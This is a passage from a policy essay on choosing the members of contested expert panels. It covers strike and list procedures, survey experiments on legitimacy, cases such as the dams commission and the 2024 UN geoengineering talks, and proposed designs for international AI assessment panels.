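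The table applies this to the twelve candidates, with industry writing the list and campaigners choosing six people from it.

| Names on industry's list | Industry's people | Neutrals | Campaigners' people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 11 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A list of nine names produces the same panel as giving each side three strikes, because industry leaves three people off the list and the campaigners then pass over three more. With ten names on the list, industry loses its only member. To set the length k fairly, Barberà and Coelho suggest that one party choose it and the other then decide whether to write the list or pick from it, as when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. In this example the first party would choose nine.

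None of these lists produces the slate with two people from each set. Strikes and lists both favour candidates whom nobody strongly dislikes, so they suit a convenor who wants neutral experts but work poorly for putting committed opponents on the same panel. A convenor who wants opponents can let the two parties split the appointments. If industry names three members and the campaigners name the other three, the same twelve candidates produce a panel with three people from each camp and no neutrals.

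The committee that draws up a list can also choose badly on its own. *How to choose a non-controversial list with k names* examines six voting methods that institutions use for this task. Under all six, honest voting can produce a list that leaves out someone whom a majority of the committee prefers to one of the people on it, even when another list would have avoided this.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

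The twelve candidates have labels that everybody accepts, and the convenor knows how each camp scores every panel, whereas real convenors have to guess. One who overestimates industry's fear of having no panel may propose four campaigners' people and end up with no panel. Both camps have a reason to exaggerate their willingness to leave, and the convenor cannot easily tell a bluff from a real threat. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the official knew the voters' preferences, and considered only a single vote. If a camp expects a second list, it loses little by rejecting the first, so a take-it-or-leave-it offer stops working.

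Strikes are also open to manipulation. If two groups both want to keep a notorious lobbyist off the panel, each may save its strike in the hope that the other will use one, and the lobbyist may get through. Both groups may also strike someone they prefer to the person chosen. Barberà and Coelho give an example under the JAMS rule in which both parties strike the candidate each ranks fourth out of ten and end up with the one each ranks fifth. Neither could do better by changing only its own strikes and rankings. If the groups nominate the candidates, they can also put forward someone extreme so that the other side wastes a strike.

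Barberà and Coelho's results also depend on the assumption that replacing a member with someone a party likes better always improves the panel for that party. This is reasonable for three arbitrators with similar training, but less so for a scientific panel, where a party might want a particular toxicologist only if there is also a statistician to check her work.

Finally, each camp in the example acts as a single decider. Tsebelis notes that a parliament of five equal parties can pass more laws if any three are enough than if the same three must always agree. Similarly, a camp of five organisations will accept more slates if it decides by majority than if any one organisation can veto a slate. But an organisation outvoted within its camp can still attack the panel in public, much as the German boycotters did after BUND joined the nuclear waste commission.

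## Whether a panel's make-up changes how its findings are received

Convenors tolerate vetoes and long bargaining over names because they expect people who consider a panel fairly chosen to accept its findings. Whether this works depends on the audience. Organised groups often follow the choice of each member, governments have to decide whether to act on the report, and most of the public never learns who the members were.

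### Survey experiments on the public

*Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) reports three experiments on climate negotiations, using a large international sample recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first experiment, participants chose five people to represent their country at the next UN climate conference. Most split the places about evenly between government officials and people from outside government. Telling participants beforehand that the talks should be transparent and representative, or that they should be effective, did not change the mix.

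In the second experiment, one group saw a delegation of officials only, and another saw one that also included people from an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. The two groups gave nearly the same answers about how transparent and representative the talks would be and whether the delegation had the skills to reach a good agreement. Participants somewhat distrusted the business representatives but rated the environmentalists, scientists and officials about the same.

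The third experiment tested how ratings respond when a delegation's make-up changes. Some participants rated talks with a mixed delegation, learned that only officials would attend from the next year, and rated the talks again. Others started with the officials-only delegation and then learned that outsiders would join. Gampfer (2013), in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, describes the fall in the first group's ratings as dramatic and the rise in the second group's as substantial, but gives no figures. Part of the shift may come from the design, because people who rate the same talks twice, with one piece of news in between, can easily guess that the news is supposed to matter.

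If the result for delegations also holds for panels, a convenor would lose a little public support by never giving campaigners a seat, and more by taking seats away. But people may want different members on a panel, which judges evidence, than on a delegation, which bargains for its country.

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, used better samples. In late 2016 the polling company YouGov surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States, chosen to match each country's population. Each treatment group of around 820 people read one favourable statement about the UN or the International Monetary Fund, such as that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. They then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10, and a control group rated it without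 reading anything.

| What the statement credited the organisation with | Gain in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decisions | 0.460 |
| Open decision-making | 0.425 |
| Sharing benefits equally | 0.383 |
| Solving problems | 0.368 |
| An equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

All six gains in confidence were statistically significant when Dellmuth and colleagues pooled the three subjects they asked about: war, the economy and climate change. The largest was about as big as the control group's gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the International Monetary Fund. The statement about an equal say, which is the nearest to a fair choice of members, had the smallest effect, and that effect was not significant for any single subject. None of the six effects was significant for climate change alone, but the groups for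 each subject were smaller, which made real effects harder to detect.

None of the statements were about who sat on a body. Dellmuth and colleagues do cite a study by Tana Johnson, which found that people see international organisations as less legitimate when major states get a special say, such as a veto. A convenor who lets one powerful camp block nominees may therefore lose support from others, although Johnson studied states, not advocacy groups.

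### Experiments on a scientific board

The closest test involving a scientific panel is a survey about the EPA's Science Advisory Board, the agency's main panel of outside scientists. In 2017 the EPA barred its own grant holders from serving on the board, and by 2020 the number of members with industry ties had tripled, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2020), which had sued over the rule. Drummond, Gray and colleagues asked Americans about boards with different majorities (*Public perceptions of federal science advisory boards depend on their composition*). Respondents thought a board with a majority of industry scientists was more likely to promote business interests than one with an academic majority. They tended to think academic-majority boards were the most likely to base decisions on evidence, according to ASU News' *General public sees government science advisers through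 political lens, ASU researcher finds* (2020).

The University of Michigan's *Public Perception of Federal Science Advisory Boards* reports that liberals were less likely than conservatives to believe that an industry-majority board would protect health and the environment or decide without bias. The same list of members can therefore gain the trust of some people and lose that of others, so a convenor who wants general acceptance cannot find the right proportions by asking what the average person thinks.

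Another experiment varied the shares of academic and industry scientists on imaginary EPA boards, as well as the boards' advice. In *Industry-Dominated Science Advisory Boards Are Perceived To Be Legitimate*, participants accepted industry-dominated boards only when the boards called for stricter control of risks. This fits the rule of thumb that people believe a witness who testifies against his own interest. If a company scientist signs a finding that hurts the company, the public may be more likely to accept the report, but the company may not be, just as Jan Veltrop's signature on the dams report did not win over the dam builders' association.

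In a Pew Research Center survey, 58 percent of American adults said that industry funding lowered their trust in research findings, and 52 percent said that review by an independent committee raised it.

All these experiments gave people information they would seldom meet otherwise. Dellmuth and colleagues think their single statement understates the effect of hearing such things repeatedly. That is right for a body that is often in the news, but most panels are not. According to Dingwerth's *Globale Politiknetzwerke und ihre demokratische Legitimation*, the dams commission's own database had more than 250 media reports, but far fewer without those on the launch in London, and most of them dealt with the commission only briefly. The public is more likely to hear about a panel's members when an organised group complains about them.

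### Governments and organised groups in eight cases

The table has one panel for each of the eight cases, except nuclear energy, which has two. A dash means that the accounts of the case give no information on that point.

| Panel | Who put names forward | Who could block names | Who left or stayed away | Agreement on the text | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Commission on Dams | World Bank and IUCN staff, later with interest groups | Campaigners, by threatening to leave | China's member | All 12 signed | Most campaign groups, Germany and the EU in favour; China, India and the dam industry against |
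| Agricultural assessment | Governments, firms, campaign groups | Any four bureau members | CropLife, two Syngenta authors | 57 governments approved | Greenpeace in favour; Australia, Canada and the US withheld approval of the global summary |
| Climate panel, seventh assessment | Governments, observers, bureau members | The elected bureau | The US announced its exit | Authors still at work | – |
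| Cancer agency, glyphosate | The agency | The agency | – | Consensus of the members | California acted on it; Monsanto and some congressmen attacked it |
| British radiation committee | Ministers | Ministers | – | Ten of 12 | A health agency relied on it; two members wrote a rival report |
| German waste commission | Parliament | Parliament | Most anti-nuclear groups | 14 votes to one | A 2017 bill followed part of it; BUND and the boycotters objected |
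| US vaccine panel, from June 2025 | The health secretary | A court, if the choice broke the law | The secretary had dismissed all 17 earlier members | Split votes | Medical groups sued and a judge suspended the votes |
| EU expert group on AI, 2018 | The Commission | The Commission | – | Guidelines, after a dispute over "red lines" | One member criticised them in the press |
| UN panel on AI | Applicants and governments | The General Assembly, for the whole list only | – | One report, though no member endorses every point | No vote by governments; outside critics questioned its priorities |

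Agreement within a panel was a poor predictor of how its findings were received. Every commissioner signed the dams report, but several of the governments most important to dam building rejected its guidelines. The signatures seem to have helped campaign groups, which cited signatories from the opposing camp when pressing lenders. The German commission's near-unanimous vote did not persuade the groups that had refused to join.

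Having seats on a panel did not guarantee that a camp would accept its findings. Syngenta and the American government both had seats on the agricultural assessment's bureau, and neither accepted the result in full. A firm whose product is at stake probably cares more about the verdict than about who reached it, and complaining about the members is a convenient way to object to the verdict.

The World Bank accepted the broad values of the World Commission on Dams (WCD) but refused to adopt its guidelines. The same 12 members produced both, so the commission's membership cannot fully explain the Bank's response. *Reflections on the WCD as a mechanism of global governance* argues that bodies like the commission are better at spreading norms than at making global rules, which is consistent with this outcome.

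The table cannot show that a different membership would have changed any of these outcomes. The cases are not a random sample, and nearly all the panels faced disputes over their membership or leadership. Convenors also tend to include rival camps when a dispute is already bitter, so any greater hostility toward inclusive panels may be due to that earlier dispute.

The bias can also favor inclusive panels. Conca (2002), in *The World Commission on Dams and trends in global environmental governance*, points out that the commission arose when both the builders and the critics of dams felt stymied. Camps in that position have more reason than most to accept a joint report, so an inclusive panel would look better there than elsewhere. Conca leaves open whether anyone could repeat the model in other disputes.

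The last column also mixes different kinds of response, since a government can praise a report, adopt it as a standard or just decline to vote against it. Much of the evidence comes from people who have taken a side. Two of the newest panels, on climate and AI, have not yet been tested by a government or company losing money because of what they wrote.

### Dingwerth's test of the dams commission

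In his English article *The Democratic Legitimacy of Public-Private Rule Making* (2005), the German political scientist Klaus Dingwerth assesses the dams commission's democratic legitimacy by its inclusiveness, transparency and accountability, regardless of how it was received.

He credits the commission with involving a fairly broad range of participants, including interests that other bodies often push aside. His main objection is that the convenors thought in terms of governments, business and civil society, which left out people who depend on rivers in other ways. Women, for instance, manage much of the world's household water but had no category of their own. He also considers it hard to justify in democratic terms that two organisations, the World Bank and IUCN, drew up the categories.

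Dingwerth also objects that the commission treated every interest as equal. It counted both a turbine maker that wants a contract and a family that may lose its home as stakeholders. A test based on rights would have separated them, and he finds it ironic that the commission's report recommended that approach for future dams.

The commission was open with its documents, putting nearly all its studies online, with drafts, and inviting comments by email and post. But it did not publish its criteria for choosing commissioners or Forum members, and it kept its meeting minutes closed. Relying on the internet also favoured richer countries. Dingwerth cites figures from 2002 in which 59 percent of Americans were online, compared with 3 percent of people in China and 0.67 percent in India, two countries with many dams. Most of the studies were available only in English.

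Accountability was the weakest point, because no one could vote the commissioners out or formally overrule them. An informal check partly made up for this, since the commission knew that its report would achieve little unless the main parties to the dispute accepted it. Dingwerth traces this check to the dispute, in which some groups could stop dams and others could build them anyway, rather than to the commission's design. It therefore protected only those who already had such power.

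Dingwerth thinks that negotiations between governments have a clear advantage over rule-making outside them where voters elect those governments, but he says both have democratic deficits, of different sorts. In a later book, which covers the commission and two other cases, he argues that rule-making outside governments can be as democratic as rule-making between them if it is designed properly.

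### The case for elected governments

Briscoe, the World Bank's former water adviser, sees a much greater advantage for elected governments than Dingwerth does. He recalls a meeting near Cape Town after the report came out, where South Africa's water minister, Ronnie Kasrils, confronted his predecessor Kader Asmal, the commission's chair. Kasrils said they had fought for decades for an elected government and that following the guidelines would mean "surrendering this hard-earned power to groups of NGOs".

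Kasrils's government had defeated minority rule only a few years earlier and had a large majority, so it had a stronger claim than most governments to speak for the poor. Such a claim is weaker for people whom a majority can outvote. A displaced village is usually a small minority in its own country, and people downstream across a border have no vote in the country that builds the dam.

Governments were also divided. Dingwerth reports that the recommendations were welcomed mainly by governments of industrialised countries, while developing countries feared for their economic growth. Briscoe says that when the Bank's board discussed the report, developing countries led the discussion and rich countries did not contradict them. The American director then telephoned a vice-president to warn that the Bank's position would make it very hard for the United States to support the next round of the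 Bank's fund for poor countries. Both groups of governments answered to voters, but voters in rich countries would not have gone without the electricity or irrigation at stake.

### People without an organisation

Briscoe and Dingwerth disagree about the commission, but both describe it as leaving out scattered groups of people. Dingwerth says that in practice the convenors considered only groups with an effective veto in the dispute over dams. He is concerned about people downstream, whom a dam may help or harm and who live too far apart to organise easily. Briscoe is concerned about the people who benefit, who he writes are usually many but scattered. Someone who switches on a light may not know that a dam supplies the power. The people whom a dam harms are fewer and easier to identify, and many campaign groups concentrate on them.

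Groups that can walk out of a negotiation over panel seats tend to neglect people such as electricity users and downstream fishermen, because nobody has to win them over. Each organised group uses its leverage to seat its own candidates, and the seats run out. The dams campaigners did use their leverage for others, since Medha Patkar's movement consisted largely of people facing displacement, who would have had no seat without it. But displaced people had a movement because they lived together and faced the same loss on the same river, unlike electricity users and downstream fishermen.

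Briscoe argues that poor people want dams more than activists admit, citing a Sussex University study of the Indian press. The study found that English-language papers, whose readers were about 2 percent of the population, were more likely to oppose new dams than papers in local languages. Newspapers' positions may not reflect their readers' views, and the study does not show whom a convenor should appoint. But it suggests that foreign observers hear more from one part of a country's population than from the rest.

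Poorer regions lose out simply because they have less money. Dingwerth compares the dams commission with the talks on ISO 14000, a set of international standards for corporate environmental management. Delegates to those talks paid their own costs. At one decisive meeting in Oslo, 92 percent of industrialised countries attended and voted, compared with 16 percent of developing countries. Companies at the talks could reject a standard they disliked, while producers in poor countries felt they had to adopt whatever emerged to compete.

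Poorer regions have been better represented where their governments had a vote or the convenor counted members by region, as on the climate panel and the UN's AI panel. No organised group backed women in any of these selections, yet they fill nearly half the places on both panels. But someone has to decide beforehand which groups to count, and neither panel reserves places for people who live with a technology but haven't studied it.

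A panel can study how a technology affects a group without giving that group a seat. Dingwerth notes that the dams commission's studies covered the effects on people downstream extensively, although he could not easily tell how it had tried to involve them. The commission had no member who would have withheld a signature on their behalf.

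## Which procedures suit panels on frontier technology

Convenors developed most of these procedures for panels on dams, crops and chemicals, which many people outside those industries understood well. Far fewer outsiders know the newest AI systems, so a procedure that produces an acceptable panel on dams may produce an AI panel that cannot access the evidence.

### What is different about AI

A few companies have much of the expertise. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that 91 percent of the notable AI models of 2025 came from private firms, which therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. The dams commission could look for experienced planners in ministries, universities and river authorities, but the people who know most about an unreleased model work for its developer.

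Most of the developers are in the United States and China. American institutions produced 59 of the notable AI models of 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. When China left the dams commission, the other members could still study dams elsewhere, but an AI panel without American cooperation would have trouble learning about more than half of these models.

Much of the evidence is confidential. According to the UN panel, the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. One promising way to detect dishonesty is to train a classifier on a model's internal activity, but outsiders need deeper access to a closed model to do this.

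Findings also go out of date within months. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. The UN panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The UN took about four and a half months to get from its call for candidates to the General Assembly's vote, long enough for roughly one doubling at the faster rate. The climate panel's assessment cycles last six to seven years, according to Tony Oweke's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations.

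Finally, AI's critics disagree with each other. Tucker and colleagues faulted the UN panel for giving catastrophic risk more room than the harms AI already causes, while other critics consider catastrophe the main problem. Critics also have reason to disagree about models whose weights anyone can download, because campaigners against dependence on foreign firms may want more of them and campaigners against AI-assisted attacks may want fewer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that these models let countries keep sensitive data at home and that developers can't revoke access to them, but also that developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse.

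### Letting the camps choose

If stakeholder groups choose some of the members, as they did for the dams commission, one trusted person can keep a whole movement involved, and the same could happen on an AI panel. But the opponents of dams agreed on candidates, whereas critics of AI would probably propose rival ones, and the convenor would have to choose which critics to include. Companies would also have a stronger bargaining position than the dam builders did. A panel loses campaigners' approval if they walk out, but it can lose access to evidence if a developer does.

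Reserved seats guarantee a group a place without months of bargaining over names, but the convenor has to define the group in advance. Germany's parliament reserved two seats for environmental associations, but the boycotters did not regard one of the members as a spokesman for their cause. A seat for AI campaigners would draw the same complaint from more factions. Seats reserved by subject would work better, because people can agree that a panel needs a labour economist without agreeing on what she should conclude. Reserving seats this way would also have broadened the UN panel, where about four in five members work mainly on AI.

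Limited strikes, which let each group remove a fixed number of candidates, are quick enough for a fast-moving field. A convenor can list enough candidates to fill every seat after the strikes, but the groups might still remove everyone with an important kind of experience. Suppose a convenor lists 60 candidates for 40 seats and gives four groups five strikes each. If only eight of the 60 have recently worked inside a leading developer, two groups could remove all eight. The convenor could prevent this by filling a few seats from a separate list of people with inside experience and allowing fewer strikes against that list.

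Requiring each group to publish its reasons would discourage frivolous strikes and let candidates answer false claims. It would help least where the reasons depend on secrets. If the United States or China struck one of the other's researchers from the list on security grounds, it would probably not publish the evidence.

### Letting governments choose

Governments name advisers to the International AI Safety Report, but independent experts write it. More than 100 of these experts contributed to the 2026 edition and had full discretion over its content (Bengio, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). This arrangement suits a yearly report because governments can give their views without negotiating the text line by line.

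Government nomination works less well as a source of expertise. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid change in AI. The panel also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Many nominees would therefore have to rely on the authors. The governments of the two countries that host most developers can nominate well-informed people, but they also have an economic interest in those developers' success.

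Voting on a single list kept states from trading vetoes over the UN panel's members and let the Assembly appoint the panel over American opposition. The same procedure would have these benefits for any technology on which a few powerful states disagree with the majority. But a vote cannot force developers to hand over data, and American companies may be less willing to help a panel that Washington rejects. The members' three-year terms are also long for this field. Someone appointed in February 2026 for knowledge of the latest systems could still be serving in early 2029, so a convenor might do better to put a core group to a vote and let it add specialists each year.

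### Company observers and public comment

The cancer agency excludes people with conflicts of interest from its decisions and lets companies send observers. An AI panel could easily adopt the same exclusion, and could then defend its findings against the charge that employees had judged their own employers.

The observer role would not work as well on AI panels. The agency's working groups rely on public evidence, so they can check much of what an observer tells them. An AI company's observer would often be the only person present who had seen the data, and could choose which parts to mention. The EU's scientific panel can ask the AI Office to demand information from a developer, but no law gives the UN panel a similar option. A panel that excludes company staff and cannot demand evidence has to rely on companies to share it voluntarily.

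Former employees could fill part of the gap, but only for a while. Someone who left a developer two years ago still understands how developers train and test models, but may know little about the current ones.

Public comment on provisional names would be the easiest procedure to adopt. The cancer agency posts its list about two months before a meeting, but two or three weeks would probably be enough for an AI panel. Outsiders could point out undeclared shareholdings, start-ups or grants, which matter in a field where many academics have company ties. The convenor would also receive contradictory complaints about candidates' opinions. It would need to announce beforehand that it will act on undisclosed interests and missing disciplines but will not remove anyone for a published view. A reserve list, like the one the European Commission keeps, would let it replace a candidate without a new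 call for applications.

### The solar geoengineering proposal of 2024

All these procedures depend on governments wanting a panel. In 2024 governments could not agree to set up an expert group on solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles high in the atmosphere. The dispute ended the plan before anyone had been nominated.

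Switzerland and Monaco submitted the proposal on solar radiation modification in December 2023 for the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi (Ross, *Safety fears stall U.N. bid to examine sun-blocking climate change tech*). Guinea and Senegal initially backed it but later withdrew their support (Chatterjee 2024, *Solar Radiation Modification resolution withdrawn at UNEA-6*). The draft asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to support a "scientific expert group" and prepare a report for it. The report would cover the state of the research, who was active in the field, the risks and benefits of each technique, and ethical questions such as whether the technology would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

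The African Group, led by Djibouti, said the technology might pose existential risks to Africa and wanted an international mechanism to ensure that nobody used it. It still proposed a consultative group of scientists "with balanced regional representation" and a repository of information, including on social, legal and security questions.

The United States, supported by Saudi Arabia and Japan, opposed the group for other reasons. It wanted the World Climate Research Programme, an international network of climate scientists, to do the work. The American delegates thought policy should not get ahead of the science, and they wanted any assessment to consider benefits as well as risks. The European Union took a middle position, supporting work under UNEP but wanting a focus on risks and a much broader definition of expertise.

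The dispute over expertise was also a dispute over membership, because lawyers, ethicists and people with Indigenous knowledge would have had no claim to a seat if only climate science counted. Biermann and Gupta report in *A paradigm shift?* that many governments considered the American choice of institution too narrow, and that some delegates were alarmed that a leading geoengineering researcher co-chaired the institution's project on the subject. Their account is sympathetic to the African position, and they have written in favour of an international agreement not to use the technology.

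Campaigners objected to having an expert group at all. ETC Group's *A solar geoengineering Trojan horse at UNEA-6* (2024) argued that supporters of the technology could use the group to establish themselves "as the main reference in global discussions". In a briefing for delegates, ETC Group pointed out that experts from many disciplines had already informed UN decisions on geoengineering, and questioned what another group would produce. This kind of objection is hard to answer by offering the objector a seat, because taking the seat would help to legitimise the panel.

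The Assembly tries to decide by consensus, so one country can block a resolution. McLaren, who observed the talks with Olaf Corry, describes in *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN* (2024) how negotiators narrowed the text. The last draft asked UNEP only for a paper on options for a repository. The United States wanted a role for the World Meteorological Organization, which the African Group could not accept, and opposed collecting submissions from governments and stakeholders before "neutral scientific information" was available. Switzerland withdrew the proposal on 29 February.

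ETC Group's headline credited the defeat to countries of the global South and civil society, but its statement said that the United States and others had forced the withdrawal by refusing to include the precautionary principle. Chatterjee reports that the American delegation accepted the phrase "precautionary approach", so the gap was narrower than the statement suggests. Neither side could have got its preferred text past the other. Different membership rules might have satisfied Brazil, which asked for experts from diverse backgrounds and regions, but they would not have satisfied Pakistan, which wanted the text to call the risks "unacceptable" instead of "potential".

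The United States and Saudi Arabia had also stopped a broader Swiss proposal in 2019. UNEP commissioned an expert report anyway, but it lacked the legitimacy a resolution would have given it. After the second failure, no government submitted a proposal on the subject to the next Assembly, in December 2025. In July 2025, African environment ministers had repeated their "unequivocal rejection" of spraying particles into the stratosphere, according to SRM360, a website on the technology.

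Research continued without a panel. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the British Parliament, puts commercial and philanthropic funding at more than $60 million in 2025. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, writes that states and companies increasingly seem to seek a strategic advantage from the technology while governance lags behind. The opponents of the expert group denied the field an official endorsement, but they also lost a chance to have the field's claims examined in public.

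*UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) describes conversations with campaigners, young people and officials at the 2025 UN Environment Assembly. Some wanted a ban and others wanted stronger rules, but several worried that shutting down discussion would leave the decision to more powerful actors who work less openly. Hassan and Thompson work for a group that promotes discussion of geoengineering, and people who reject discussion altogether may have been less likely to talk to them.

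Supporters of solar geoengineering research also want an assessment. David Keith, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago, told a New York meeting in September 2026 that the field needed "trusted assessment of the science we already have" much more than new science, according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026). He added that 25 years of research had found no risk serious enough to rule the technology out. Critics who saw the 2024 proposal as a Trojan horse would be unlikely to trust a panel chosen by people who already agreed with him.

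Governments agreed by consensus to create the UN's AI panel the year after the geoengineering talks failed. Its mandate covers both opportunities and risks but excludes policy recommendations, so countries that wanted to promote AI and countries that feared it could both support the panel. An AI panel with a more contentious mandate, such as considering whether to halt training of the most advanced models, might well run into the same trouble as the Swiss proposal.

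### Published designs for AI panels

In October 2023, before Britain's AI Safety Summit, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) suggested a body inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It would assess and validate the scientific evidence on AI safety for policymakers and the public. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, helped write the proposal.

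They knew the technology well but had a stake in it, and an AI company's critics could reasonably object to its chief executive helping to design the body that would assess it. The climate panel is also a slow model for AI. Oweke writes in his Council on Foreign Relations essay that its long cycles allow extensive review of drafts, but that politics has made approving its reports increasingly difficult.

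In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued from experience with climate change that "a shared, science-based picture of reality" is an important first step toward collective action among countries with different interests and values. The geoengineering talks in Nairobi are a reason for caution about that argument, because governments there could not agree on whose knowledge to include. The argument is stronger for AI, where most governments did want an assessment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the paper, now chairs the EU's scientific panel.

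The most detailed design came from Oxford during the UN negotiations. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would give governments, independent scientists and companies separate jobs.

| Body | Members | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | 40 governments, elected for three years | Approves the slate of experts and the annual report |
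| Expert committee | 15 to 20 people without current industry or government ties | Appoints the working groups and drafts the annual report |
| Four working groups | 15 to 20 experts each, of whom at most three may have industry ties | Report every six months |
| Industry and civil society councils | Representatives of companies and of campaign and community groups | Comment on drafts; may add footnotes if unanimous |

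The proposed AI panel would bar current company and government staff from its expert committee to protect its credibility, but would admit former employees. Companies would have their own council because industry has "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks" and might share more of it in regular meetings. The countries with the most advanced AI would normally sit on the government council, since leaving them out would undermine the panel. The panel would decide by two-thirds vote, rather than by consensus as the climate panel does, because a yearly report leaves little time to negotiate. A government that disagreed with a passage could add a footnote without opposing the whole report.

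This design suits AI better than the others, especially in how it includes company expertise. It allows up to three industry-linked experts in a group of 15 to 20, or at most 15 to 20 percent. That is close to the share on the UN panel, where seven of the 40 members are company employees. But the Oxford experts would help write only the working groups' reports, while the UN panel's company employees share responsibility for its main report.

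In the UN talks, developing countries sought influence over nominations and richer countries opposed it. A council that approved the slate would have given developing countries that influence. The Oxford council could also rewrite the scientists' text if 27 of its 40 members agreed. Morse and colleagues thought political support would make the report more influential, but the report's credibility would suffer if the council changed a sentence about a company's safety record.

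The ban on government employees could also exclude many good candidates from countries where the state runs most research institutes, such as China, unless the UN exempted public universities and laboratories.

The rule on footnotes would probably not work for critics of AI. The civil society council could add a footnote only if every member agreed, and people who disagree about open models or catastrophic risk would seldom agree on the wording. The companies would have the same problem whenever large developers and small firms disagreed, although large developers could still influence the panel by deciding what data to share. If a quarter of a council's members could add a signed footnote, a minority of critics could put its objection in the report without persuading the rest.
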